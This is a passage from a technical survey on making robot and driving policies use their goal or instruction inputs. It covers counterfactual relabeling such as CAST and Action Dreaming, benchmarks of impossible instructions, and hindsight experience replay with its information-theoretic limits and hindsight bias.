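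A dataset builder could apply the same method to the joint table by testing the current policy in each cell, then sampling or recording more from the cells with the largest regret. Choosing cells by low success alone could waste samples on a goal that nobody can achieve, such as fitting a tall bottle into a shallow drawer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the levels where the agent scores lowest, rather than those where its regret is highest, can lead to goal misgeneralization when some levels have a low best possible score. This problem is easier to avoid with recordings than in the chest game, because a successful demonstration proves that the goal is achievable from that layout.

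Testing takes the most work. The table at the start of this section has 16 cells, and 20 trials in each would take 320 robot episodes per round. With 20 trials, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 11 points, so only large failures would be detectable. Using a simulator or grouping similar layouts greatly reduces the work.

A sampler also can't draw combinations of goal and scene that are missing from the data. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL produced agents that pursued the true goal only if its edits could create such levels. For a set of recordings, the equivalent is to create examples for goals that nobody pursued.

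## Adding instructions that were not carried out

Counterfactual relabeling adds a training example for a second task without recording another demonstration. For instance, an operator may have only opened a drawer that had a bottle beside it. The builder copies the recorded picture of the closed drawer and the bottle, pairs it with the instruction "pick up the bottle" and supplies the movement that would have carried out that instruction.

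### A new instruction needs a new movement

New instructions are easier to produce than movements that carry them out. A vision-language model can write dozens of instructions for one picture, but the recording contains only the movement the operator made. Pairing that movement with paraphrases of what the operator did is harmless, but it gives the policy no more reason to use its instruction. Pairing it with instructions for a different task seriously harms the policy.

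In the earlier scene, operators open the drawer half the time and pick up the bottle the other half, so the instruction provides 1 bit of information at the first step. If the builder copies every recording and gives each copy the other instruction but keeps the movement, the instruction provides 0 bits, and the policy that fits the data best ignores it. Doing this to only one recording in ten still reduces the information to 0.56 bits.

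When a new instruction is added to a recorded demonstration, the recorded movement is correct only where the original and new tasks share it. For example, a robot picks up the same bowl before taking it to either the drawer or the stove. Where the tasks diverge, the dataset builder needs a new movement that fits the added instruction.

Labels written after the fact have a milder version of the problem. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a driving model, points out that if a labeller derives the instruction from what the expert driver did, the model can infer the movement from the image alone. For example, the label "brake for the red light" is accurate, but the image already shows the red light.

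### How CAST makes the instruction and the movement

CAST, by Glossop and colleagues, creates counterfactual examples for robots that drive through offices, kitchens and parks. A policy that obeys "turn left" is much easier to train than one that obeys "follow the left wall", so CAST uses the simpler policy to supply movements for the harder instructions.

A program first cuts each recorded trajectory into segments, starting a new one wherever the robot's heading changes by more than a set threshold. If the heading stays roughly constant for ten steps, the program labels the segment "go forward" or "stop", depending on the distance covered. The other four of the six atomic commands are "turn left", "turn right", "adjust left" and "adjust right". The program assigns the labels from the robot's movement alone, without using the images.

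Glossop and colleagues then train an atomic policy, which predicts a short sequence of movements from a picture and one of the six commands. They report that it follows its commands very well, because each command in its training data summarizes the movement paired with it.

Next, a vision-language model (GPT-4o) uses the pictures from each recording to write several candidate instructions that describe what the robot did. It then gets the list of atomic commands and drops any candidate that contradicts them. For example, it would drop "Move down the hallway on the right" if the robot turned left.

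The same model then proposes alternatives. It receives the picture at the start of every segment, the commands and the surviving instructions. It picks one of these segment boundaries, which Glossop and colleagues call decision points, and writes a new instruction and the atomic command that would begin to carry it out. In their prompt's example, the robot went forward twice and then turned left toward a door. The alternative is to turn right, with the instruction "Move away from the door on the left".

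The atomic policy takes the image at that boundary and the new command and produces a short movement. Glossop and colleagues join this movement to the part of the recording that came before it and label the combined sequence with the new instruction. They then fine-tune PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on the original and counterfactual examples together.

Joining the pieces this way pairs the frames before the branch, which show the old movement, with a new instruction. This is harmless if the robot was driving down the middle of a corridor, which works equally well for a left or right turn. But if it was already drifting toward the door on its left, those frames train the policy to drift left when the instruction requires a right turn. Attaching the new instruction only from the branch onward would avoid this.

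### The bound behind the method

Glossop and colleagues motivate CAST with a lower bound on conditional mutual information. Let l be the full instruction and c the atomic command. Then

I(a; l | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | l, o).

The first term on the right is large when the examples for one picture cover many commands, and the second is small when each instruction fits only one command. At a corridor junction where the instructions lead equally often to a left turn, a right turn and straight ahead, and each instruction fits only one of these, the bound is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Six equally common commands would give 2.58 bits, the most this bound can guarantee.

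The right-hand side equals I(c; l | o), the information that the instruction provides about the command. The proof treats the command as computed from the movement, as it is when the program segments a recording. The bound then follows from the data processing inequality, because the command can't carry more information about the instruction than the movement does.

In the counterfactual examples, however, the vision-language model first writes the command, and the atomic policy then converts it into a movement. If that conversion is imperfect, the inequality for the written command reverses, because the conversion can only lose information that the command contained. In the extreme case, if the atomic policy always drove straight, the right-hand side would remain at 1.58 bits at the junction while the instruction provided 0 bits about the movement.

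The bound holds again if the builder recomputes the command from the generated movement, using the program that segmented the recordings. Discarding every example in which the recomputed command differs from the written one would be an easy way to check the atomic policy.

The bound also doesn't depend on whether the instructions are true. Consistently wrong labels, like the swapped drawer and bottle labels earlier, would satisfy it, but labels that are wrong at random lower the information. Glossop and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels are imperfect and vary in quality with the model and the prompt.

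Labeling errors could matter a great deal. At a junction with two equally common turns, if 30% of the labels named the wrong turn, the instruction would provide only 0.12 bits of information about the turn instead of 1. Some errors do less damage, because a label can misname a bench and still describe the right movement.

### Does the CAST policy follow instructions?

Glossop and colleagues compared their policy with a standard VLA trained on the same recordings and descriptions of what the robot had done, but without the counterfactual examples. They tested both policies on 27 instructions in an office hallway, a shared kitchen and a park, with five trials each.

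The paper describes the gain as 27%, and the project page, *Counterfactual Labels Improve Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describes it as a doubling. Both are right if the 27% means percentage points. The paper gives the CAST policy's success rate as 53%, which puts the standard VLA at 26%. The counts for individual instructions give a somewhat lower rate for the CAST policy and a larger gap:

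| Type of instruction | Example | CAST policy | Standard VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | "Move to the orange chair" | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Keep to a structure | "Move along the white wall" | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Position relative to an object | "Move to the left of the pole" | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| Total | | 68 of 135 (50%) | 23 of 135 (17%) |

By these counts, the counterfactual examples tripled the success rate. Some of that improvement may come from the policy learning new movements rather than using the instruction better. According to the project page, the original recordings mostly show robots driving down the middle of hallways or staying in open areas. The counterfactual examples show the policy how to approach an object at the side or stay close to a wall, movements it would need for these tasks even if it used its instruction perfectly.

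Eight of the instructions form four pairs that differ only in the side: the left or right glass wall, and the left or right of a chair, a pole and a pillar. These pairs allow a stricter test because one run can't satisfy both instructions in a pair. If the robot starts from the same place for both, a policy that ignores its goal can succeed in at most half of the trials on average. The CAST policy succeeded in 19 of 40 trials. It may have chosen the correct side more often than that and then failed for other reasons, such as collisions, but the counts don't show that it used the words "left" and "right".

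The standard VLA succeeded in 12 of these 40 trials. Ten of those successes were at the pillar, where it passed on the correct side in all ten trials. A policy that ignored its instruction would get all ten right at most about once in a thousand attempts. Either the standard VLA followed the instruction there, or the two policies' pillar results are in the wrong columns. If those results were swapped, the CAST policy would have 27 successes in 40 trials and the standard VLA would have 4, which would be fairly good evidence that the counterfactual examples taught the policy to distinguish the sides.

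Two other comparisons help show where the gain comes from. Glossop and colleagues let a vision-language model steer the atomic policy directly, choosing a command at each step of the test. This used the same kind of components as CAST but succeeded in only 26 of 135 trials. They explain that a model writing labels afterwards can choose what to label, while a model steering a robot has to answer at every step. They also trained a much smaller network on the CAST data, and it succeeded in 44 trials, nearly twice as many as the standard VLA. The data therefore seem to matter more than the size of the network, although the large network trained on the CAST data did best.

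According to the project page, CAST also improved a robot arm's performance on manipulation tasks with distractors, by about as much as in navigation. Applying the method to arms takes extra work, though. Glossop and colleagues note that commands such as "turn left" depend only on the robot's own motion. A command such as "grasp the cup" also depends on where the cup is, so a program can't identify it from the arm's movement alone.

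### Movements without pictures

CAST adds movements but no new images. If the robot turned left at a junction, the recording doesn't show what it would have seen after turning right. The counterfactual example therefore ends after a short movement, and the policy has to learn the rest of the task from other recordings in which a robot was in a similar place. This may work well in a dataset of many corridors, but it will work less well for places that robots in the data never went, such as the narrow gap beside a row of desks.

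A movement generated from one still image can't show how a pedestrian responds when the robot turns toward them, or how the robot should then correct its path. Moving obstacles make driving harder for any policy, so measuring the effect of the missing later images would require comparing a CAST policy with one trained on real recordings of the same manoeuvres, both with and without people in the way.

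Glossop and colleagues mention generated images and simulation as ways to extend CAST. Image generators could fill in the missing pictures. In simulation, the builder doesn't have to guess what a different movement would have led to.

### Every command for every scene

Driving researchers used a version of this idea several years before CAST. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), a teacher first learns to drive with access to the exact state of the simulated world around it, which a real car wouldn't have. A student that sees only camera images then learns to imitate the teacher. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the approach as influential because the finished policy needs only its sensors.

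The teacher is important for the goal input because it can provide actions for commands that the driver did not carry out. A human driver at a junction demonstrates one command. If the teacher learned from recordings labelled with commands, it can produce an action for "turn left", "turn right" and every other command from the same state, and the student trains on all of these at once. Codevilla and colleagues' branched network, described earlier, updates only one branch for each recorded frame, because each frame has one command. The teacher's actions for the other commands allow each frame to train every branch.

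Since the teacher can do this in any state, it can also label the situations the student gets into while driving. If the student turns right and ends up too close to the kerb, the teacher can supply the correction. The training data then include pictures of what happens after each choice, unlike CAST's data.

The quality of the answers depends on the teacher, which learned from recordings with one command each. Its answer for a right turn at a corner where nobody turned right is therefore an extrapolation. If the teacher learned to ignore the command at that corner, it would give the same action for all four commands, and the student would learn the same shortcut. A builder can detect this by counting how often the teacher's actions at a junction differ between commands.

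The survey also describes some later methods that learn from the trajectories of all the vehicles the recording car observes. If a neighbouring car turns right where the recording car turned left, its trajectory is a real demonstration of the other command in nearly the same scene.

Renz and colleagues applied the idea to free-form language in a task they call Action Dreaming. They had a rule-based expert drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved part of the simulator's state, including the positions and speeds of other vehicles. A program could then compute alternative futures for the car from any saved moment, such as changing lanes, speeding up, crossing a stop line or steering toward a traffic cone. Each future comes with an instruction, a flag for whether it would be safe and a sentence explaining why the car can or can't follow the instruction.

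The program computes these futures without rerunning the simulator. It moves the car with a simple model of steering and replays the other vehicles along their recorded paths, whatever the car does. Renz and colleagues call this treating the world as "on rails". It is reasonable over short periods but distorts some cases. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, the replayed vehicle keeps its speed and hits the car, so the program marks the lane change as a collision. A real driver would probably brake, and the lane change might only have been inconsiderate.

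The labels should still be more accurate than CAST's, since the program has the cone's position and doesn't have to recognise it in an image. Like CAST, the method produces no images of the alternative future. That matters less during training because the model predicts a whole stretch of path from one moment, but the training data still has no views from the pavement the model learns to drive onto.

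Instructions such as "drive into the cone" make the language necessary, because the scene alone would not suggest that movement. They also teach a car to do dangerous things on request, so Renz and colleagues add a switch as another input. When the switch is on, the model should predict the movement that matches the instruction, however unsafe, and when it is off, the model should reject unsafe instructions. Half of the training examples come from the expert's own driving and half from the alternative futures, and the switch is on for half of the latter. The correct response to the same picture and dangerous instruction depends on the switch, so the model has to use all three inputs. The model also keeps the ability to carry out unsafe instructions.

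### Which moments to label

*Counterfactual VLA*, a driving study, gives some evidence against adding alternatives to every frame, even when a program can write them automatically. The study is separate from Glossop and colleagues' similarly named policy, CounterfactualVLA. The driving model first writes a short plan, such as keeping its speed and then changing lane, and can then criticise and revise the plan before it predicts a path.

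Its counterfactual labels are reasoning traces in which another vision-language model explains why the predicted plan is worse than the expert's. Unlike everything described so far in this section, they contain no new goal and no alternative movement for the car to learn.

The researchers selected scenes in which a better plan should lead to a much better path. To find them, they compared the path that the model predicted from its own plan with the path that it predicted when they supplied the plan. They then trained one model with labels for only these scenes and another with labels for the whole dataset. The *Counterfactual VLA* supplement reports four measures of distance from the path that the expert drove:

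| Error (lower is better) | Selected scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, best prediction | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Final distance, best prediction | 1.799 | 1.830 |
| Average distance, mean over predictions | 1.457 | 1.419 |
| Final distance, mean over predictions | 3.947 | 3.834 |

The paper concludes that labelling everything slightly harms performance, but the results are mixed. The model with all the labels did 1% to 2% worse when scored on its best prediction and about 3% better when scored on the mean. The many extra labels therefore improved performance only slightly at best, and the model stopped to write a critique in 67% of scenes, compared with 22% for the model with fewer labels.

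A related experiment suggests that repetition does more harm than extra coverage. Repeating the counterfactual examples 10 or 100 times, together with the examples that had plans, eventually increased the error on held-out scenes. The best mixture used every example once. Repeating a few rare recordings to balance a dataset carries the same risk.

An added instruction provides no information at a frame where every feasible goal needs the same movement, however well the instruction is written. CAST avoids many such frames by branching only where one segment ends and another begins. A builder could go further and, as in the driving study, run the current policy twice on the same frame with two instructions that call for different movements. The builder would then add counterfactual examples where the policy makes the same movement both times.

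### Instructions that the scene can't satisfy

The examples so far all add a goal that the agent could have achieved. A builder can also add instructions that are impossible in the scene, such as "pick up the bottle" when there is no bottle. No movement would carry out such an instruction, so the correct label is a different kind of response, which is to hold still, report the problem or ask for clarification.

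Policies without such training tend to repeat a learned motion even when the instruction is impossible or meaningless. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the experimenters removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where it usually stood. When they instead replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the policy still picked up the salad dressing and moved it toward the basket.

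Researchers classify impossible instructions in several ways. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should abstain, includes categories for physical infeasibility, missing capability, contradictory requirements and false premises (such as an instruction to close a drawer that is already closed). *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) separates conflicts within the sentence from conflicts between the sentence and the scene. This distinction matters for training because a policy can learn to reject a self-contradictory sentence without looking at the picture, so such examples don't teach it to compare the instruction with the scene.

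The same benchmark distinguishes instructions that wrongly assume where an object is from instructions that say where to put it. If the bowl is on the table, "Pick up the bowl on the stove" is impossible, but "Put the bowl on the stove" is valid. A labelling program that only checked whether the bowl was on the stove would mark both as impossible.

*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh et al., 2025) trained a VLA to handle two types of impossible instructions in RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The first type names a plausible object from a related task that is missing from the scene. If the scene contains a jar and the instruction is to close the blue safe, the model should reply that it doesn't see a safe and ask whether the user means the jar. The second type is absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and the model should refuse and stop. About 65% of the training episodes contained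 the plausible type, in a tenth of their steps, and about 20% contained the absurd type.

In tests on nine tasks with 25 episodes each, the model detected every plausible false instruction and, going by the results for individual tasks, about 96% of the absurd ones. The text gives 97.78% for the absurd ones, but that is the average over both types. A baseline without this training detected none, as expected, since it had learned only from instructions that could be carried out. On ordinary instructions, the trained model succeeded 42.7% of the time and the baseline 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Learning to refuse therefore didn't noticeably reduce the model's ability to do its tasks.

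Hsieh and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings reports improvements of 58.89% in detection and 27.89% in successful responses, while another version of the abstract reports 97.56% and 50.78%. The larger figures fit the task results, in which the trained model succeeded 70% of the time and the baseline 19%, averaged over ordinary and false instructions.

Adding impossible instructions can make a goal input necessary without anyone recording new movements, but the policy may learn only when to refuse. Suppose operators only ever opened the drawer in a layout that has no bottle. Adding "pick up the bottle" with the response "hold still" to half of the examples raises H(g | o) from 0 to 1 bit and lowers the goal-blind ceiling to 50%. The policy can then succeed by doing the scene's usual task if the instruction names it and refusing otherwise. It doesn't have to look for the bottle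 to follow this rule, and the rule doesn't help it choose between two objects that are both present.

The nine RLBench tasks may have let a model learn this rule. Each task has its own scene, so a model could learn which nouns go with each scene and reject the rest without checking whether the named object is there. A policy that did this would also refuse reasonable requests. If somebody put a safe next to the jar and asked the policy to close it, the policy might reply that it saw no safe.

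Hsieh and colleagues count a response to a plausible false instruction as correct if the model switches to the right object. Asking "do you mean the jar?" leaves the choice with the user, who may not want the jar closed. If the robot closes the jar without waiting for an answer, the scene has again determined the task, even if the robot explains the switch.

Recording the same instruction with and without its object keeps a policy from using the scene's usual task to decide whether to act or refuse. For example, in one recording the operator picks up a bottle from a table, and in the other the bottle is gone, everything else is the same, and the correct response is to refuse. The policy then has to look for the bottle. The removed object should vary so that the policy doesn't learn to refuse whenever the table is emptier.

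Absence is harder to establish in navigation, because the agent may have to search a room before it can tell that something isn't there. *VLN-NF* (2026) creates such examples from ordinary navigation instructions. A program replaces the target with a plausible object that the room lacks, and a vision-language model checks that the object is absent. The agent should answer "not found", but only after it has looked, so the builder also has to supply the search. An example that goes straight from the doorway to "not found" would teach the agent to guess from the look of the room.

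## Relabeling trajectories with the goals they reached

Hindsight relabeling keeps a recorded movement and picks a goal that fits it, whereas counterfactual relabeling keeps a recorded picture and needs a new movement to go with the new goal. If a robot has to push a box to the edge of a table but leaves it in the middle, the builder replaces the goal with "box in the middle", and the failed attempt becomes a correct example of a different task. This takes no operator time or second policy, and it can be done for any trajectory because every trajectory reaches some state.

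### Hindsight experience replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known version of relabeling, which it uses to deal with sparse rewards, where an agent gets a signal only when it achieves its goal. The paper's first example is a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row, with a reward of −1 at every step until the two match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that explores at random almost never sees a reward other than −1 and has nothing to learn from. The standard agent solved the task for up to 13 bits, and adding hindsight relabeling raised that to 50.

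The method needs two functions. The goal predicate f_g(s) is 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise, and the reward is 0 when the goal is satisfied and −1 when it is not. The mapping m(s) returns a goal that state s satisfies. In the paper's robot-arm tasks, a goal is a target position for an object, the predicate checks whether the object is close enough to it, and m(s) returns the object's current position.

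Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a starting state and a goal, and run the current policy with some random variation in its actions.
2. Store every transition (state, action, reward, next state) together with the original goal.
3. Choose k replacement goals for each transition, and store a copy with each of them and a recomputed reward.
4. Draw minibatches from everything in storage and update the network.

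The relabeled copies are valid training data because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose, or that the same policy chose when given a different goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the replacement goals. "Final" uses the goal that the last state of the episode satisfies. "Future" draws k states that came later in the same episode, "episode" draws k states from anywhere in it, and "random" draws k states from the whole of training so far. Because k is the ratio of relabeled to ordinary data, k = 4 means that 80% of the stored transitions have replacement goals. Every strategy except "random" learned to push a box and to pick one up almost perfectly. "Future" with k at 4 or 8 did best overall, and only "future" nearly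 solved the third task, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach. Performance fell when k was above 8, which they attribute to the smaller share of ordinary data.

All of this is about getting a learning signal. The method helped even when the goal was the same in every episode, so the goal input carried no information. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) adapted it for agents that have no goal input and must work out their task from the rewards.

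The original agents must still have used their goals. In the pushing task, the target was a random point in a 30 cm square, and the agent succeeded if it left the box within 7 cm of the target. A policy that ignored the target could succeed at most about a fifth of the time, but the trained policy almost always succeeded. However, the agent had random targets, a box that could end up anywhere, and data it collected itself, and a dataset builder often has none of these advantages.

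### A fork in the corridor

Suppose a robot walks down a corridor to a fork, and its goal can be any square of the floor. The builder has 100 trajectories and relabels each with squares the robot later visited.

If all 100 trajectories turn left, every goal beyond the fork lies in the left branch. If that branch has ten squares, H(g | o) can be as high as 3.32 bits. But the action at the fork is always "left", so H(a | o) = 0 and I(a; g | o) = 0, and a policy that always turns left, whatever the goal, fits the data perfectly. If 50 turn left and 50 turn right, each goal identifies the turn that led to it, and I(a; g | o) is 1 bit. With a 90/10 split, it is 0.47 bits.

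Relabeling changes only the goal g. The recorded observations and actions stay the same, so H(a | o) does too. Hindsight relabeling can raise I(a; g | o) as far as H(a | o) but no further, because it can't add variety to the recorded behaviour.

Exposing the variety can make the goals much more informative about the actions. Suppose the robot in the 50/50 case turned at random, regardless of the goal it received. The original goals then carry 0 bits of information about the turn, and the relabeled goals carry 1 bit. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) models relabeled data the same way, with an actor that has no goal input producing the states and actions, and the goals taken afterwards from the states that followed.

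*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the success of hindsight relabeling to the much more diverse state-goal pairs it produces. But diverse pairs are not enough. Relabeling can turn the 100 left turns into thousands of examples, but every example at the fork still has the same action.

The choice of replacement goals matters too, because paths that split often rejoin. Let ten squares lead up to and include the fork, give each branch ten squares, and let the branches meet again in a shared stretch of 30. Half the trajectories go each way. A goal inside a branch identifies the turn, and a goal anywhere else says nothing about it, so the information at the fork equals the share of goals that fall inside a branch:

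| Strategy | Share of goals inside the branch taken | Information about the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Final | 0 of 1 | 0 bits |
| Future | 10 of 40 | 0.25 bits |
| Episode | 10 of 50 | 0.20 bits |
| Random | unrelated to the turn taken | 0 bits |

Drawing goals only from the next ten squares would restore the full bit, but the policy would then never train on distant goals. Zhou and colleagues proved that more distant goals never add information. They give two common reasons why paths rejoin: an agent can make a mistake and correct it, and many tasks can be done in several orders. Three objects can be put in place in six different orders, so a picture of the finished arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first.

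### Imitating what the agent reached

The simplest way to use relabeled trajectories is to imitate them. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) call their version goal-conditioned supervised learning. The agent attempts some goals, then relabels each state with every state it reached later and the number of steps this took. It learns to imitate the relabeled data and repeats the process with the improved policy. A trajectory of 50 steps yields 1,225 examples.

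Imitation learning can relabel a trajectory only with goals it reached. For example, a left turn at a fork shows how to reach squares in the left branch, but relabeling cannot make it an example of how to reach the right branch.

Repeated rounds matter here because the agent's behaviour changes the data. If ten of the first 100 trajectories turned right, a policy that fits them well turns right for goals in the right branch. When the agent then receives goals from both branches equally often, about half its new trajectories turn right, and the information in the new data rises from 0.47 bits toward 1. If no trajectory turned right, the next policy turns left for every goal, so the new data contain no right turns either unless the agent slips at random. With a 1% chance of a slip on each trajectory, 100 trajectories contain no right turn 37% of the time.

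Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset applies to deterministic environments. If a policy's action probabilities are everywhere within ε of the ideal imitator's, its success rate is less than εT below the best possible, where T is the length of an episode. The guarantee similarly requires that the policy that collected the data had some chance of taking every action, which rules out the 100 left turns. The bound is also loose. With 50-step episodes and an ε of 0.01, it only guarantees a success rate within 50 percentage points of the best possible.

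Detours cause another problem. If the robot turns left, comes back and then walks down the right branch, relabeling yields an example in which the goal is on the right and the action is "left". Ghosh and colleagues accept such examples because their policy also receives the number of steps remaining, and the agent only has to be at the goal when time runs out. If the policy doesn't receive the step count, "left" is the wrong label for that example.

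Relabeling also doesn't take the agent anywhere new. Lyu and Sato (2024), in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, point out that it depends on random exploration reaching the goals that matter, and that the chance of reaching a goal falls exponentially with distance. If a goal lies behind five forks and the agent takes the right branch at each one a tenth of the time, it reaches the goal about once in 100,000 attempts. A few demonstrations can solve this. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) uses demonstrations that pass through such bottlenecks, for example by grasping an object or entering a corridor, and relabels those as well.

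### Scoring one action under many goals

Reinforcement learning can get more out of the same 100 left turns if the builder knows the reward function. An off-policy algorithm usually learns a value function Q(s, a, g), an estimate of the future reward after taking action a in state s with goal g. For a recorded step from s to s′, it moves Q(s, a, g) toward

r_g(s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g),

where γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula requires that the trajectory reached g, or even tried to. The algorithm can score the left turn under a goal in the right branch, and it learns that turning left is a poor way to get there.

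The value function therefore learns to depend on the goal even though I(a; g | o) = 0 in the data. It is less clear whether the policy benefits, because choosing a turn means comparing left with right, and no recorded step contains a right turn. The estimate for "right" is whatever the untrained network outputs. With a reward of −1 per step, training pushes the estimate for "left" below an untrained estimate near 0, so the agent would probably try the right branch. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, both estimates stay near 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either branch.

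An agent that collects its own data can try the right branch and find out. With a fixed dataset nobody corrects a wrong guess, so many algorithms penalise a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound for one such algorithm. Let β be the policy that best imitates the data without seeing the goal, and let TV be the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. Then, averaged over states and goals,

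E[TV(π, β)²] ≤ E[Δ²] / (8λ²) + I(a; g | o),

where Δ is the gap in value between the best and the worst action in the data, and λ sets how strongly the algorithm holds the policy to the data. With 100 left turns there is only one action, so Δ = 0 and I(a; g | o) = 0. The right side is 0, and the policy turns left for every goal, whatever the value function has learned.

Value functions have a clearer advantage over imitation when separate recordings can be joined. Suppose ten trajectories turned right at the fork and stopped halfway along the branch, while others started at that halfway point and continued to a storeroom. No trajectory leads from the fork to the storeroom, so imitation has no example for that pair. Training a value function can still propagate value back from the storeroom to the fork. But the policy benefits only if it is also trained at the fork with the storeroom as its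 goal, and relabeling with goals from the same trajectory never produces that pair. Lyu and Sato's mixture includes such pairs because four in ten of its goals are ones the agent previously received or reached.

Zhou and colleagues found that mixing unrelated states into the training goals lowered performance for every algorithm they tested, including those with value functions. A builder could try training the value function with unrelated goals and the policy mostly with goals from the same trajectory.

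In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) score every step against every goal and update on all of them. Their network receives only the state and outputs a table of values with one row per goal and one column per action. To act on a goal, the agent looks up that goal's row, much as the command selects a branch in Codevilla and colleagues' driving network. On a version of the game Craftax with 512 goals, training this way was only 34% slower than training on one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than copying each transition once for each goal.

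The table did better than ordinary goal-conditioned networks on the large set of goals and on hard goals, but sometimes did worse on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues explain that a network that doesn't take the goal as input has to spread its capacity over all 512 goals. They got the best results by training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside the table and using the table to guide it. Giving each goal its own row keeps the goal from being overlooked among the other inputs, but different rows can still lead to the same action. The reported success rates don't show how often they did.

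### Instructions written after the fact

When goals are sentences, the mapping m(s) must turn a state into a sentence that is true of it. In a simulator, a program can do this from the objects' positions. The ACTRCE method (2019) uses a teacher that describes in words what the agent achieved.

*HIGhER* (2019) replaces the teacher with a model that learns to write the instructions. Whenever the agent succeeds, the final state and the instruction become a training example for the model, which then writes instructions for the failed trajectories. *HIGhER* reports that this nearly matches hindsight experience replay, even though it uses only signals from the environment. *ETHER* (2023) points out that the model can't start learning until the agent has succeeded a few times by chance. The model can also describe only final states, so it can't use the "future" strategy.

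A description can be true of a trajectory without showing which branch the agent took at the fork. "Walk to the end of the corridor" fits both branches, whereas "walk to the red door" fits only one. If half the descriptions in the 50/50 data are vague in this way, the instruction provides an average of 0.5 bits about the turn instead of 1. Several descriptions are usually true of the same trajectory. For example, one frame in Matthews and colleagues' Craftax can satisfy the goals of having a stone pickaxe, carrying five pieces of wood and standing next to a furnace. The labeller should choose a description that would have been false if the agent had taken the other branch.

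Vision-language models now write such descriptions for real robot recordings, but how well this works depends on what the recordings contain. Glossop and colleagues trained a standard VLA only on descriptions of what the robot had done, and it largely ignored its instructions.

### When chance decides the outcome

Relabeling can also teach an agent the wrong action if outcomes are partly random. Suppose both routes at the fork can lead to an exit. The left route always reaches it but takes 60 steps. The right route reaches it immediately 10% of the time and otherwise ends in a pit. The robot always aimed for the exit. It turned left ten times and right 90 times, and nine of the right turns reached the exit by luck.

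An imitator relabels each trajectory with its final state as the goal. Nineteen trajectories now have the exit as their goal. Ten of them went left and nine went right, so when the goal is the exit, the policy learns to risk the pit by turning right 47% of the time. The policy does use its goal input, since it always turns right when the goal is the pit, but it chooses badly when the goal is the exit.

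Relabeling causes a similar error in a value function. With four replacement goals per transition, the nine lucky right turns appear 45 times with the exit as the goal, as nine originals and 36 copies. The 81 failures appear only once each with that goal, because their copies have the pit as the goal. The agent therefore estimates that turning right succeeds 36% of the time. If reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.98, the safe route is worth about 0.30. That is well above the gamble's true value of 0.10 but below the agent's estimate, so the agent gambles.

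Researchers call this hindsight bias. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight experience replay is unbiased if the environment is deterministic and every goal is reachable from every starting state. Many simulated robot tasks meet these conditions, which may explain why the bias rarely shows up in benchmarks.

For other environments, *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias with importance sampling, which reweights the relabeled examples to undo the effect of choosing goals after seeing the outcome. It reports higher success in a range of random environments. *ARCHER* (2018) changes the rewards instead. A cruder option is to lower k. With one replacement goal per transition, the estimate in the example falls from 36% to 18%. Scoring every transition under every goal, as Matthews and colleagues do, would give the correct 10%, because the choice of goal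 no longer depends on what happened.

Errors other than hindsight bias can inflate values. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study one that appears even in deterministic environments, when an algorithm learns from several recorded steps at a time and those steps came from an older policy.

### Success rates and goal use

Most studies of hindsight relabeling report only whether the agent succeeds. A recent example is *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that imitating relabeled trajectories covers too few actions, because it gives no guidance for a goal the agent has never reached from a given state. Their method adds a second term that pulls the policy for the current goal toward the average of what it would do for the other goals visited in the same trajectory.

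| Task | Hindsight experience replay (DDPG) | Hindsight experience replay (SAC) | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box | 10.2% | 9.4% | 60.5% |
| Pick up a box | 15.3% | 10.8% | 35.4% |
| Reach with a robot hand | 23.4% | 17.6% | 75.5% |

DDPG and SAC are two standard off-policy algorithms. Andrychowicz and colleagues' agents learned to push almost perfectly, so the low scores in the middle columns probably reflect much shorter training, and the table measures learning speed more than final performance. In a separate pushing test with random noise added to the actions, the methods that relied only on imitating their own behavior were the most sensitive to the noise, as the hindsight-bias example suggests.

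These gains don't show that the agent uses its goal better. Lei and colleagues' extra term may well help the agent explore, and a success rate can't separate that from reading the goal more accurately. At the fork, the term can work against the goal. If the robot aims for the right branch but turns left, the goals visited after the fork all lie on the left, and the term rewards the policy for turning left when its goal is on the right, which the value function has to outweigh.

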